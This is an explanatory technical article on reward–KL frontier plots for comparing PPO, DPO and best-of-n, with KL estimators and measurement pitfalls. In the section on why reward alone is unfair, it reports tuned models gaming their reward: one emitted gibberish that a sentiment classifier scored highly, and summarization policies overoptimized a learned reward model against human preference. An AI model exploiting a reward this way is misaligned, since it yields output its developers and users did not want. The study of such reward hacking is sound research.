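# Reward–KL frontiers for comparing preference optimization methods

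## What a reward–KL frontier shows

A reward–KL frontier is a curve showing the highest reward that a tuning method has reached, or that any method could reach, at each level of KL divergence. Reward is a score for how well a language model's responses match human preferences. KL divergence from the starting model measures how much tuning has changed the model's behavior. Researchers draw these curves to compare methods, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe the practice as customary in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

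### Policies, rewards and KL

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, this makes it a policy, which is a rule for selecting actions. Preference optimization starts from a reference policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning).

The reward comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To train it, researchers ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, then fit the network so that preferred responses tend to score higher. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that response a beats response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), which depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(a) and r(b). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize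 from human feedback*, trained reward models this way on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On news summaries, which its training data did not include, their larger model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

Even a good reward model is an approximation, and tuning can exploit its errors. Researchers therefore distinguish proxy reward, the score from the learned reward model that a method optimizes, from gold reward, the score from the judge they treat as the truth. People are the natural gold judge, but their labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models on those labels, which let them measure both the gold and proxy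 reward of any response. Some plots show win rate instead of reward on the vertical axis. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a policy's response beats a baseline's response, with a tie counted as half a win.

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a tuned policy π, a reference policy ρ and a prompt x, it is

KL(π || ρ) = the average of log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π.

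Averaging again over prompts gives one figure per policy, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. If tuning raises the probability of the good response to 0.9, the KL is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0, and a policy that always gives the good response has a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The frontier's axis uses KL(π || ρ), with the tuned policy first. In the same example, the reverse, KL(ρ || π), is 0.51 nats.

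Real responses contain many tokens (words or pieces of words), and small changes at each token add up. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for a KL divergence of 6 to 10 nats when they tuned a model to write 24-token story continuations.

### Why reward alone is an unfair comparison

Comparing methods by reward alone would often favor the one that had drifted furthest. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for continuations that a sentiment classifier rated as positive, and placed no limit on drift. The model learned to answer quite different prompts with the same string of gibberish, full of repetitions of "easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. The classifier was trained on real product reviews, so its scores meant little on such text.

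Errors in a learned reward model cause a less obvious version of the same failure. Stiennon and colleagues tuned a series of summarization policies under progressively weaker limits on drift, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, even though the reward model predicted continued gains. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One heavily optimized policy summarized posts about a broken fridge, a lost job and a secretive girlfriend in almost the same words, each time misspelling "thought" and ending with a plea for help. This regime, in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, is called overoptimization.

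Drift can also damage abilities that the reward does not cover. Beirami and colleagues want a small KL because it implies that the tuned policy largely preserves what the reference policy could do. The evidence supports a looser link. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and measured how much performance the models lost on old ones. In a small image-classification network, KL accounted for nearly all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In language models the fit was weaker (R² = 0.71), and the researchers computed KL in the opposite order from the frontier's axis, with the original model first. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that removing an explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of their runs. They attribute the protection of old abilities to training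 on the model's own samples. KL is best read as a rough warning of lost ability, and a benchmark of those abilities is better evidence where one exists.

### The objective and its exact solution

The standard way to combine the two concerns is to subtract a charge for drift from the reward. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

average reward under π − β × KL(π || ρ).

The coefficient β sets how much average reward must rise to justify an increase in KL. At β = 0.1, a change that adds one nat of KL improves the objective only if it raises average reward by more than 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid and to discourage collapse onto a few responses. In their storytelling tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, since they asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL term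 for coherence.

This objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

tilted(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This tilted policy is the solution because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π || tilted). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals the tilted policy.

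If the good response in the two-response example earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives the good response with probability 0.73, at a KL of 0.11 nats. At β = 0.455 the figures are 0.90 and 0.37 nats, and at β = 0.2 they are 0.99 and 0.65 nats. Lowering β traces a curve of reward against KL that rises and flattens. For any reward function, no policy can earn more of that reward than the tilted policy with the same KL.

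Tuning methods are needed even though the formula for the tilted policy is known, because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, so practical methods approximate the tilted policy in other ways.

### How each method moves along the KL axis

PPO is an online reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that it trains on responses sampled from the current policy. In each round the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] from each score. The algorithm then makes responses with better-than-expected scores more likely, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy. A larger β holds the final policy closer to the reference, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs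 with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KLs. For some experiments they instead chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the measured KL was too high and lowering it when the KL was too low. KL also depends on how long training runs. Gao and colleagues saw it grow roughly with the square of the number of steps when they used no penalty. A PPO curve can thus come from several penalties, several target KLs, or successive checkpoints of one run.

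Not every training recipe still uses the KL penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on post-training, Lambert lists recent recipes for tool-using models that omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He also observes that rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. KL can still be measured and plotted for runs without a penalty, though the case for plotting it is strongest when the reward is learned.

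DPO dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the tilted policy so that it expresses reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a trainer can compute directly from a preferred response a and a rejected response b:

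loss = −log σ(β log[π(a|x)/ρ(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/ρ(b|x)]),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Minimizing it raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO in this form is an offline method: it trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons. Its position on the KL axis depends on β and on the number of training steps. With a smaller β, the policy's probabilities must shift further from the reference to express the same strength of preference, so KL tends to be larger.

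DPO starts from the same objective as PPO but can arrive at a different policy. The DPO loss involves only the responses in the dataset and leaves the probabilities of all others unconstrained. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an artificial example with three responses, where the reference policy gives the third zero probability. PPO converges on the first response, while DPO can give the third a probability of 0.9. The KL of that DPO policy is infinite by the definition above.

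Best-of-n changes no weights. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure still defines a new policy, whose KL depends on n. In the two-response example, best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, so the good response has a probability of 0.75 and the KL is 0.13 nats. Best-of-4 reaches 0.94 at 0.46 nats. For real models, researchers have long used log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues proved to be only an upper bound on the true KL. By this formula, the 1,000 samples per prompt that Gao and colleagues first drew correspond to about 6 nats, and the 60,000 in their largest experiment to about 10. Reaching a higher KL therefore takes much more compute, and the samples have to be drawn again for every query.

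### Reading the plot

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) includes a representative plot. The horizontal axis is KL, and the vertical axis is the gain in reward over the reference policy, so an untuned model is at the origin. A black curve marks the ceiling, estimated from 10,000 reference responses per prompt by varying β between 0.01 and 10. No method can reach the gray region above it. Separate series of points show best-of-n for values of n up to 10,000, checkpoints from PPO, and checkpoints from GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The best-of-n points lie close to the black curve, and the PPO and GRPO points lie well below it. The plot omits DPO because DPO does not use an explicit reward model.

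The reference policy and the reward function determine the ceiling. The other series show what particular runs achieved, and one may be low because the run was short or its settings were poor. In an early plot of this kind by Ziegler and colleagues, PPO policies fell clearly short of the optimal curve after 2 million training samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

Researchers compare two series using Pareto dominance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Here the objectives are high reward and low KL. Suppose the good response in the earlier example comes in two wordings, each with a reference probability of 0.25. A policy that raises both wordings to 0.45 earns an average reward of 0.9 at 0.37 nats. A policy that puts 0.9 on one wording and gives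 the other zero probability earns the same reward at 0.99 nats, so the first policy dominates it.

One curve dominates another when it lies above it at every KL that both cover. The vertical gap between them is the extra reward at equal KL, and the horizontal gap is the difference in KL at equal reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports a horizontal gap on a summarization task, where DPO had a 25% higher KL than the paper's own method at the same reward. If the curves cross, neither dominates, and the better choice depends on how high a KL is acceptable.

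A claim that one method dominates another can be wrong if the points are misplaced. Both coordinates are usually estimates, and the horizontal one does not always measure the same quantity for every method. For example, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, dominates the frontier on three datasets. DAR penalizes drift from both the initial policy and the current one, and the paper plots DAR against a blend of the two KLs. A DAR policy and a baseline policy can therefore have the same horizontal position even if they have drifted different distances from the reference policy.

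Two methods may not be comparable even at equal KL. The policy that dropped one of the two good wordings had more than twice the KL of the other policy, yet it favored good responses over bad ones no more strongly. KL reflects every change in a policy's probabilities, including changes unrelated to reward. It may therefore be a poor measure of optimization pressure, meaning how hard a method has selected for proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they advised against using KL to compare how much optimization different algorithms have done.

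## Measuring reward and KL for a trained policy

To plot a trained policy, a researcher estimates its average reward and its KL from the reference policy. For policies trained with PPO or DPO, both estimates can use the same batch of responses. The policy answers prompts it did not train on, a judge scores the answers, and the researcher computes each answer's probability under both the policy and the reference policy. Best-of-n needs separate treatment because no network outputs the probabilities of the policy it defines. The choices a researcher makes in measuring reward and KL can change which method appears better.

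### Designing the sweep

One training run covers only part of the KL axis, so researchers train each method at several values of β or, for PPO, several target KLs, as in the original DPO paper. Values of β spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, cover the axis better than equal steps. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²), so halving β quadruples the KL.

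Saving checkpoints during each run adds points to the frontier with little extra compute. But at the same KL, an early checkpoint from a run with a weak KL penalty can earn a different reward than the last checkpoint from a run with a strong one. Checkpoints from the same run also share a random seed, so their results are far from independent.

The researcher must then decide which points to show. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plots every checkpoint from online and offline versions of IPO, a relative of DPO, trained on four preference datasets. Such a plot shows the scatter, but it includes policies that nobody would choose.

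In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with their own method, KLQ, by plotting only the final point of each run. These points show the result of a complete training run at a given penalty. The researchers drew smoothed curves through the points, which fell in places as KL grew, and they took this as a sign of substantial noise in training.

A third option is the upper envelope, which keeps only the points that no other point dominates and connects neighboring ones with straight lines. The lines are justified because a policy can choose at random between two others for each response. Its reward is then the weighted average of their rewards, and its KL is no higher than the weighted average of their KLs.

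An envelope shows what a method can achieve with good settings, but measurement noise biases it in favor of methods with more points. Suppose several policies from each of two methods all have the same true reward at about the same KL. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 5 points will overstate the true reward by about 0.12 on average, and the best of 20 by about 0.19. The method with 20 points will therefore look better by about 0.07 on average.

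Giving every method the same number of runs and checkpoints removes most of this advantage. Choosing the policies on the envelope with one set of prompts and remeasuring them on another removes the overstatement caused by noisy evaluation. New training runs are still needed to distinguish a good setting from a lucky seed.

Unequal tuning also distorts a comparison, and it matters which method the tuning favors. Tang and colleagues used one fixed group of settings for the online method but pooled a whole sweep for the offline one. This gave the offline method more chances to produce a high point, yet the online method generally did better at the same KL, so the imbalance makes their result more convincing. Brown and colleagues used default settings that other developers had already optimized for PPO, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues swept the settings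 of PPO and GRPO extensively and showed only the best run of each in their main plot. Both algorithms still fell well below the theoretical ceiling, even though this choice favored them.

### KL over whole responses

To estimate KL, a researcher samples responses from the tuned policy π and sums log π − log ρ over the tokens of each response, where ρ is the reference policy. The estimate is the average of these sums, first over the responses to each prompt and then over prompts. Responses from the reference policy or a preference dataset can't be used in this average, because KL is defined here as an average over the tuned policy's responses.

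Adding over tokens works because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Tang and Munos (2025) state the general result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions, where the expectation is over responses sampled from the tuned policy.

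Per-token and per-response figures can therefore differ greatly. A policy that drifts by an average of 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats over 200-token responses, but only 2.5 nats over 50-token responses. Two policies with these response lengths would share a horizontal position on a plot in nats per token, but would be 7.5 nats apart on a plot in nats per response. Only per-response figures belong on a plot with the ceiling set by the tilted policy or the best-of-n formula, because both concern whole responses.

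Converting between nats per token and nats per response is risky when response lengths vary. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 2 nats, and another has 400 tokens and a total of 20 nats. The average is 11 nats per response. Dividing the combined 22 nats by the combined 500 tokens gives 0.044 nats per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 250 tokens recovers 11. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates, 0.02 and 0.05, gives 0.035, which converts to 8.75 nats per response.

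Tuning can also change response length. A policy that learns to write longer answers accumulates more KL even if its KL per token stays the same. This extra KL counts toward the total, and reporting the mean length beside each point lets readers see where it came from. The sum includes the token that ends a response, since learning when to stop is part of the change, but not any padding after it. If an experiment caps response length, every method needs the same cap, because the cap excludes any KL that would have accumulated after it.

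### Estimators for the horizontal axis

The log-ratio is the simplest of three estimators that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defined. Let r = ρ(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response y sampled from the tuned policy π. Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

Each gives one number per sample, and the estimate of KL is the average.

k1 is right on average, but it is negative for any response that is more probable under the reference policy. When the two policies are close, positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving a small average under a lot of noise. k2 is never negative and is much less noisy in that situation. Its average is not exactly the KL, though the two nearly agree when the policies are close.

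k3 takes k1 and adds r − 1. This term averages zero under π, so the estimate stays right on average, and the term tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise. k3 is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The means were 0.1 apart in one test (true KL 0.005) and 1 apart in the other (true KL 0.5). The last two columns below show the same estimators on the two-response example, in which tuning raised the probability of the good response from 0.5 to 0.9. Noise is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, and all entries are multiples of the true KL.

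| Estimator | Bias, KL 0.005 | Noise, KL 0.005 | Bias, KL 0.5 | Noise, KL 0.5 | Bias, two responses (KL 0.37) | Noise, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.79 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.23 | 0.91 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.83 |

At a KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5, it takes 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3. k3 was better in both of Schulman's tests, and he concluded that it seemed strictly better, but it is slightly noisier than k1 in the two-response example.

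Frontier plots usually extend to several nats, where k3 can be much worse if r is the ratio for a whole response. At a KL of 10 nats, a typical r is around e⁻¹⁰, but its expected value is 1. That expected value depends on responses that the tuned policy almost never generates and the reference policy generates far more often. If the sample contains none of them, r averages close to zero and k3 comes out about one nat below k1. If the sample does include one, the estimate can jump. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that the variance of k3 can be infinite.

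Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed the problem in a GPT-2 model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

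Computing k3 for each token and then summing avoids these huge ratios and is still right on average. Some settings do call for ratios over whole sequences, such as training diffusion language models, which do not have to write text from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports experiments in this setting where the exponential in k3 magnified instability in the likelihood estimates, while k2 stayed smooth.

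Amini and colleagues propose a more precise alternative, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. At each position in a response, the two models assign probabilities to every token in the vocabulary, and k1 uses only those of the token that the policy happened to sample. The new estimator uses all of them. It computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions,

the sum over tokens v of π(v|text so far) × log [π(v|text so far) / ρ(v|text so far)],

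and adds the results over positions. Only the sampled text itself remains random. The estimate is right on average and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. In the GPT-2 test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples.

For plotting, k1 is usually adequate when the KL is several nats, since an error of 0.16 in 6.76 is about 2%. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is better when the evaluation code has access to the full next-token distributions, and it adds little computation beyond that needed to generate the responses.

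### Why a good estimator can be a bad training loss

Training code uses the same formulas, but training requires the gradient of the KL rather than the value used in a plot. The gradient measures how the KL changes with a small change in the network's parameters. Such a change alters both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Differentiating an average of k1, k2 or k3 captures only the change in the formula's value for responses already sampled, and misses the change in how often the policy produces them.

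Tang and Munos derived the gradient that results from differentiating each estimator. The gradient of k1 averages zero because the probabilities sum to one, so using k1 as a penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(ρ || π) instead of KL(π || ρ). Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL value. But if the code applies k2 token by token, it computes only part of the gradient because it ignores the effect of early tokens on later ones.

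PPO usually subtracts k1 from the reward, which also gives the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues proved this equivalent to using k2 as a loss on whole responses, if the responses come from the current policy. They describe the k3 loss, which GRPO uses, as a first-order approximation. The correct gradient weights each response by log(π/ρ), while the k3 loss weights it by 1 − ρ/π. These weights are 2.3 and 0.9 for a response that has become ten times as probable, and −2.3 and −9 for one that has become a tenth as probable. The k3 loss therefore restrains the increase too weakly and corrects the decrease too strongly.

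In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, but some runs were unstable when k1 was used as a loss. Putting k3 in the reward caused training to collapse, while using it as a loss kept training stable despite the biased gradient. Configurations with unbiased gradients produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

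None of this invalidates a measured point, since a policy has a definite KL however it was trained, but it does affect what we can infer about an algorithm from its curve. A run that uses k3 as its loss moves toward an optimum other than the tilted policy, and the same β can constrain the policy by different amounts in two training libraries. The horizontal axis should therefore show measured KL, not β, and a comparison should state how each method applied its penalty.

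Noise in the gradient can matter even when the gradient is unbiased. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a gradient based on k1 and 18 with a Rao-Blackwellized gradient, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. The Rao-Blackwellized group supplied 76% of the points on the envelope of all 36 models, and 95% of those below 5 nats. These shares do not measure how far apart the two groups' curves were. The gain also came from changing the estimator during training. Changing it only when measuring an existing policy gives a more precise estimate of the policy's position but does not improve the policy.

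### Matching the sampling settings

The same network defines different policies at different sampling temperatures. Temperature divides the network's raw scores for the next token before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Reward and KL describe the same policy only if they are measured at the same temperature.

In the two-response example, the tuned policy gives the good response 90% of the time at temperature 1, with a KL of 0.37 nats, and 98.8% of the time at temperature 0.5, with a KL of 0.63 nats. A researcher who measured reward at temperature 0.5 but KL at temperature 1 would plot a reward of 0.99 at 0.37 nats, although the highest attainable reward at that KL is 0.90.

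Another mistake is to sample at one temperature and compute log-probabilities at another. In the same example, sampling at 0.5 and scoring at 1 gives 0.56 nats, which is not the KL of the policy at either temperature. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies.

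The reference policy needs a stated temperature too. If its temperature is 1, even an untrained copy of it sampled at 0.7 has a positive KL. The extreme case is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If the reference policy gives each chosen token a probability of 0.8, a 200-token greedy response has a KL of about 45 nats, whether or not the policy was tuned.

Truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, can cause another problem. If the reference policy is also truncated, the tuned policy may sample a token that now has zero reference probability, which makes the KL infinite. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids these problems and is a sensible default. Shah and colleagues evaluated each model at its training temperature, which was 1 in their main experiments. If users will use the model at another setting, a separate plot at that setting is more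 informative.

### Choosing the vertical axis

Proxy reward measures how well a method optimizes its own target. The tilted policy for that reward sets the maximum proxy reward at each KL, so a curve far below this maximum indicates weak optimization. Even a high curve does not establish that the responses are good. Comparing methods by proxy reward also favors PPO over DPO, because only PPO trains against the scores being plotted.

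Rewards have no natural zero under the Bradley–Terry model, so a plot should show the gain over the reference policy on the same prompts. Separately trained reward models may also use different scales, so a gap of 0.5 on one plot may mean more than the same gap on another.

Gold reward shows whether gains on the proxy carry over to the gold judge, and overoptimization appears as a falling gold-reward curve. When the gold judge is a model, the result is only as reliable as that model. The researcher also has to keep the judge out of checkpoint selection or measure the selected policies again on new prompts. Otherwise, the envelope partly reflects optimization of the gold reward.

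Win rate doesn't require a reward scale and can be measured with human judges. Tang and colleagues measured win rate against a fixed baseline policy, using a separate "golden" preference model as the judge, and cautioned that their curves were not directly comparable with the reward curves of Gao and colleagues. Win rate depends on the baseline and has little room to rise as it approaches 100%.

Win rate also ignores margins. If the judge always prefers the response with the higher reward, a policy that raises the reward of every response by 0.1 wins every comparison. A policy that raises it by 2 on 40% of responses and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest wins only 40% of comparisons, though its average gain is 0.74. Reward and win rate would rank these two policies in opposite orders.

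Brown and colleagues found such a disagreement between KLQ and PPO. The two methods had nearly the same curves of proxy reward against KL, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty they tested, on both summarization and dialogue. The evidence for this preference is thin, because each comparison used only 32 prompts, shown to the judge in both orders, and the confidence intervals were wide even at the 80% level.

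### Error bars on both axes

Reward and KL vary with the sampled responses, the choice of prompts and the training seed. The standard deviations that Amini and colleagues report come from drawing new responses to the same 512 prompts, so they leave out variation between prompts. If KL had a standard deviation of 3 nats across prompts, the choice of 512 prompts would contribute a standard error of 0.13 nats, comparable to the noise from sampling responses. Treating many responses to a few prompts as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Bootstrapping avoids this if it resamples prompts and keeps all of each prompt's responses together.

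Those intervals describe one trained policy, so a claim about a training method needs several seeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, although their axes were reward minus a KL penalty and the probability of a bad output. They averaged each point over 10 seeds in one experiment and 5 in the other, and gave a 95% confidence interval on both axes. Bad outputs were too rare for the usual normal-distribution formula, so they bootstrapped the intervals.

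Uncertainty grows quickly as the number of seeds falls. Under the usual t-distribution formula, a 95% interval extends 0.7 standard deviations either side of the mean with 10 seeds, 1.2 with 5 and 2.5 with 3. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that its method, RGPO, had the highest reward and the lowest KL of the online methods it compared. Its KL was about 0.36, against 0.43 for PPO. The plot shows individual seeds as small markers and their means as large ones, which is good practice, but there were only three seeds. If two methods were equally good, the first would still beat the second on a given axis in all three paired runs one time in eight.

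Errors in KL and reward are often correlated. A run that happens to drift further may also earn more reward, which moves its point along the method's curve without shifting the curve. Separate error bars for KL and reward do not show this correlation, and they can overlap even when one curve is reliably higher. A more direct test is to repeat the sweep with several seeds, interpolate each seed's curve at a few chosen KLs, and compute an interval for the difference in reward at each KL. Using the same prompts for both methods narrows that interval because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel.

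## Placing best-of-n on the KL axis

The KL estimators used for PPO and DPO do not work for best-of-n, because no network outputs the probability that best-of-n returns a given response. This probability depends on how the reward model ranks the response against everything else the reference policy could generate. Researchers usually compute KL from n alone instead, with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

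### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, all possible responses can be ranked by proxy reward. A response's rank u, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of responses sampled from the reference policy.

The rank of a single draw is uniform on [0, 1], so its density is 1 everywhere. For example, the rank falls in the bottom 30% with probability 0.3.

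Best-of-n keeps the highest of n ranks. The highest is below u only if all n are below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). Since the reference density is 1, this is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) = n·u^(n−1).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) both write best-of-n in this form, as a reweighting of the reference policy. For best-of-2 the ratio is 2u, so the top response becomes twice as likely, the median response stays as likely, and the worst response almost never appears.

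KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log u du.

Integration by parts shows that the integral equals −1/n, which leaves

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao, helps explain the result by comparing best-of-n with a policy that keeps drawing until it gets a response in the top 1/n of the ranking. That policy makes every response above the cutoff n times as likely, so its KL is exactly log n. Best-of-n selects less strictly, because its winner sometimes comes from below the cutoff. Its KL is lower by (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 nat when n is large.

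The formula does not include the reward model, the language model or the prompt, so the KL is the same for every prompt and has no sampling error. Rescaling the reward does not change the KL, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. In PPO's objective, by contrast, doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. The quality of the reward model does not affect the KL either, so a scorer that assigned each response an arbitrary but fixed number would still put best-of-64 at 3.17 nats, with no expected gain in gold reward.

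The KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives KL(reference || best-of-n) as n − 1 − log n, which is about 59 nats for n = 64.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie on reward and that no single response has a noticeable probability. If one response has a reference probability of 0.5, half of all draws land on the same rank, so the ranks cannot be uniform. And when both draws in best-of-2 are that response, selection has no effect.

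Both assumptions are there to ensure that no single reward value accounts for a noticeable share of the reference policy's responses. The two-response example violates this because half of the draws earn 1 and half earn 0. Best-of-2 then has a KL of 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. An automatic check that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one causes the same problem, even if the answers are worded in many different ways.

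Researchers disagree about how restrictive these assumptions are. Beirami and colleagues call the assumption that no two responses share a reward fairly unrestrictive. Mroueh calls it strong, says it usually fails in practice, and therefore also analyzes a weaker version that allows shared rewards.

Mroueh's proof replaces uniform ranks with draws from an exponential distribution and writes the reward as a non-decreasing function of a draw. The KL between the largest of n exponential draws and a single draw is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Applying the function to both cannot increase their KL, so this value is an upper bound on the KL between the corresponding reward distributions. The bound is exact if the function is reversible, which requires the reward to have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.

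No language model meets that condition exactly, because every response it can write has some positive probability. Gui and colleagues argue that the discrepancy is negligible in practice because there are so many possible responses and each one is so improbable. When the assumptions fail, the true KL is lower than the formula's value, so the formula is only an upper bound.

### How far a given n reaches

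The table gives the formula's value for several n, and the KL that doubling n would add.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | KL added by doubling n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

Doubling n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) to the KL, which approaches log 2 (about 0.693 nats) as n grows. Once n is large, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

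Best-of-n therefore covers only the low end of the KL axis with a practical number of samples. Stiennon and colleagues list best-of-n policies with n from 8 to 512, which span 1.2 to 5.2 nats by the formula. Their PPO policies range from 1.8 to 19 nats. Reaching 19 nats with best-of-n would take about 485 million samples per prompt. With 500 prompts, a plot that stops at n = 1,000 needs 500,000 scored responses, and extending it to n = 60,000 would take 30 million.

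### From a footnote to standard practice

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote in 2020, without deriving it. Two years later, Hilton and Gao presented it in the OpenAI post as exact for any distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model's output distribution consists entirely of point masses, so applying the formula to one requires assuming that they are all small. Beirami and colleagues note that the post's derivation left this assumption implicit.

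The formula soon became routine. Gao and colleagues used it to compute KL for best-of-n in their study of overoptimization, citing Stiennon and colleagues. Mroueh names six works that treated it as an equality, including both of these papers.

The formula's values can easily end up beside figures that measure distance from a different model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) has a table column for KL from GPT-3. It lists 0.55 nats for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, estimated from sampled texts of 64 tokens, and 3.17 nats for best-of-64, calculated with the formula. But best-of-64 chose among samples from FeedME, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, so the 3.17 nats is its distance from FeedME. Its distance from GPT-3 could be quite different.

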